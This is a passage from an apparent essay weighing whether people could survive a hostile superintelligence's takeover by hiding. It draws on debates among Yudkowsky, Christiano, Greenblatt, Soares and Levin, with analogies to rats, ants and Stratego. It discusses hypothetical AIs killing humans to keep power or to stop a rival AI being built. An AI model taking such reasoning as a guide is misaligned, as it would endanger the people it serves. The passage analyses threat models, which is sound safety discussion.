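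Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He compares this to $77 for a man with $170 billion, who still doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues the opposite in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend more than that on many goals, including protecting strangers and the environment.

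Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would not spare people just because doing so would take few resources. But Christiano's argument requires only that one of the many motives a complicated mind might have gives it a weak reason to spare them. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would care about, so the probabilities in this debate are guesses.

Hiding could harm people if the AI wanted to keep some of them alive. Greenblatt considers an AI that boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter. The AI could not bring people there if it didn't know where they were.

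Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that, and it would kill people without the AI having to look for them. Hiding could help mainly in the other cases, where the AI kills people to gain or keep power, or because it wants them dead.

Supporters of hiding often compare people to pests such as rats and ants, which humans haven't eliminated despite being far more intelligent. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* predicts that a superintelligence will spare people who aren't building a rival AI, because "a god will not bother with killing ants", but a reader replies that humans kill a lot of ants.

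Rats survive partly because they breed so quickly. If a rat population doubles every two months, it recovers from a 90% loss in about seven months. A human population growing at 3% a year would take almost 80 years. People also hold back from killing rats, since poisoning every rat in a city would endanger pets and children. When people are determined enough to eradicate a species from an area, they sometimes succeed. Conservationists declared South Georgia free of rats in 2018, after helicopters had scattered poisoned bait over the island.

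An AI might have more reason to hunt people than people have to hunt ants. *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off...* includes the argument that humans would search for every ants' nest if each one stood on a pile of gold, and that people hold chip factories and other things an AI would want. People could also build a second superintelligence. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources.

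People living with stone tools could not build a rival superintelligence, so they might be safer than engineers in a bunker. But they would have given up nearly every means of fighting back or recovering.

Secrecy would be more useful to people who could still fight than to a group with no means of attack, because the AI would have to prepare for what they might do. Even a very strong chess player would be in trouble if it could see only its own pieces and the enemy's pawns, because it would have to guard against many possible attacks at once. But hidden information alone didn't stop Ataraxos from beating the Stratego champion, as it inferred a great deal from the moves it could see.

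If other AIs or armies were still resisting, the hostile AI might have no drones to spare for remote camps. But the war could ruin the land hidden people lived on. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because each AI might have to seize resources quickly to avoid losing.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that a partial disaster would last. He expects people to fight back unless the AI disarmed them almost instantly, so he predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, even people who wanted only to be left alone would be in danger, because the AI could not be sure which hidden groups were planning an attack.
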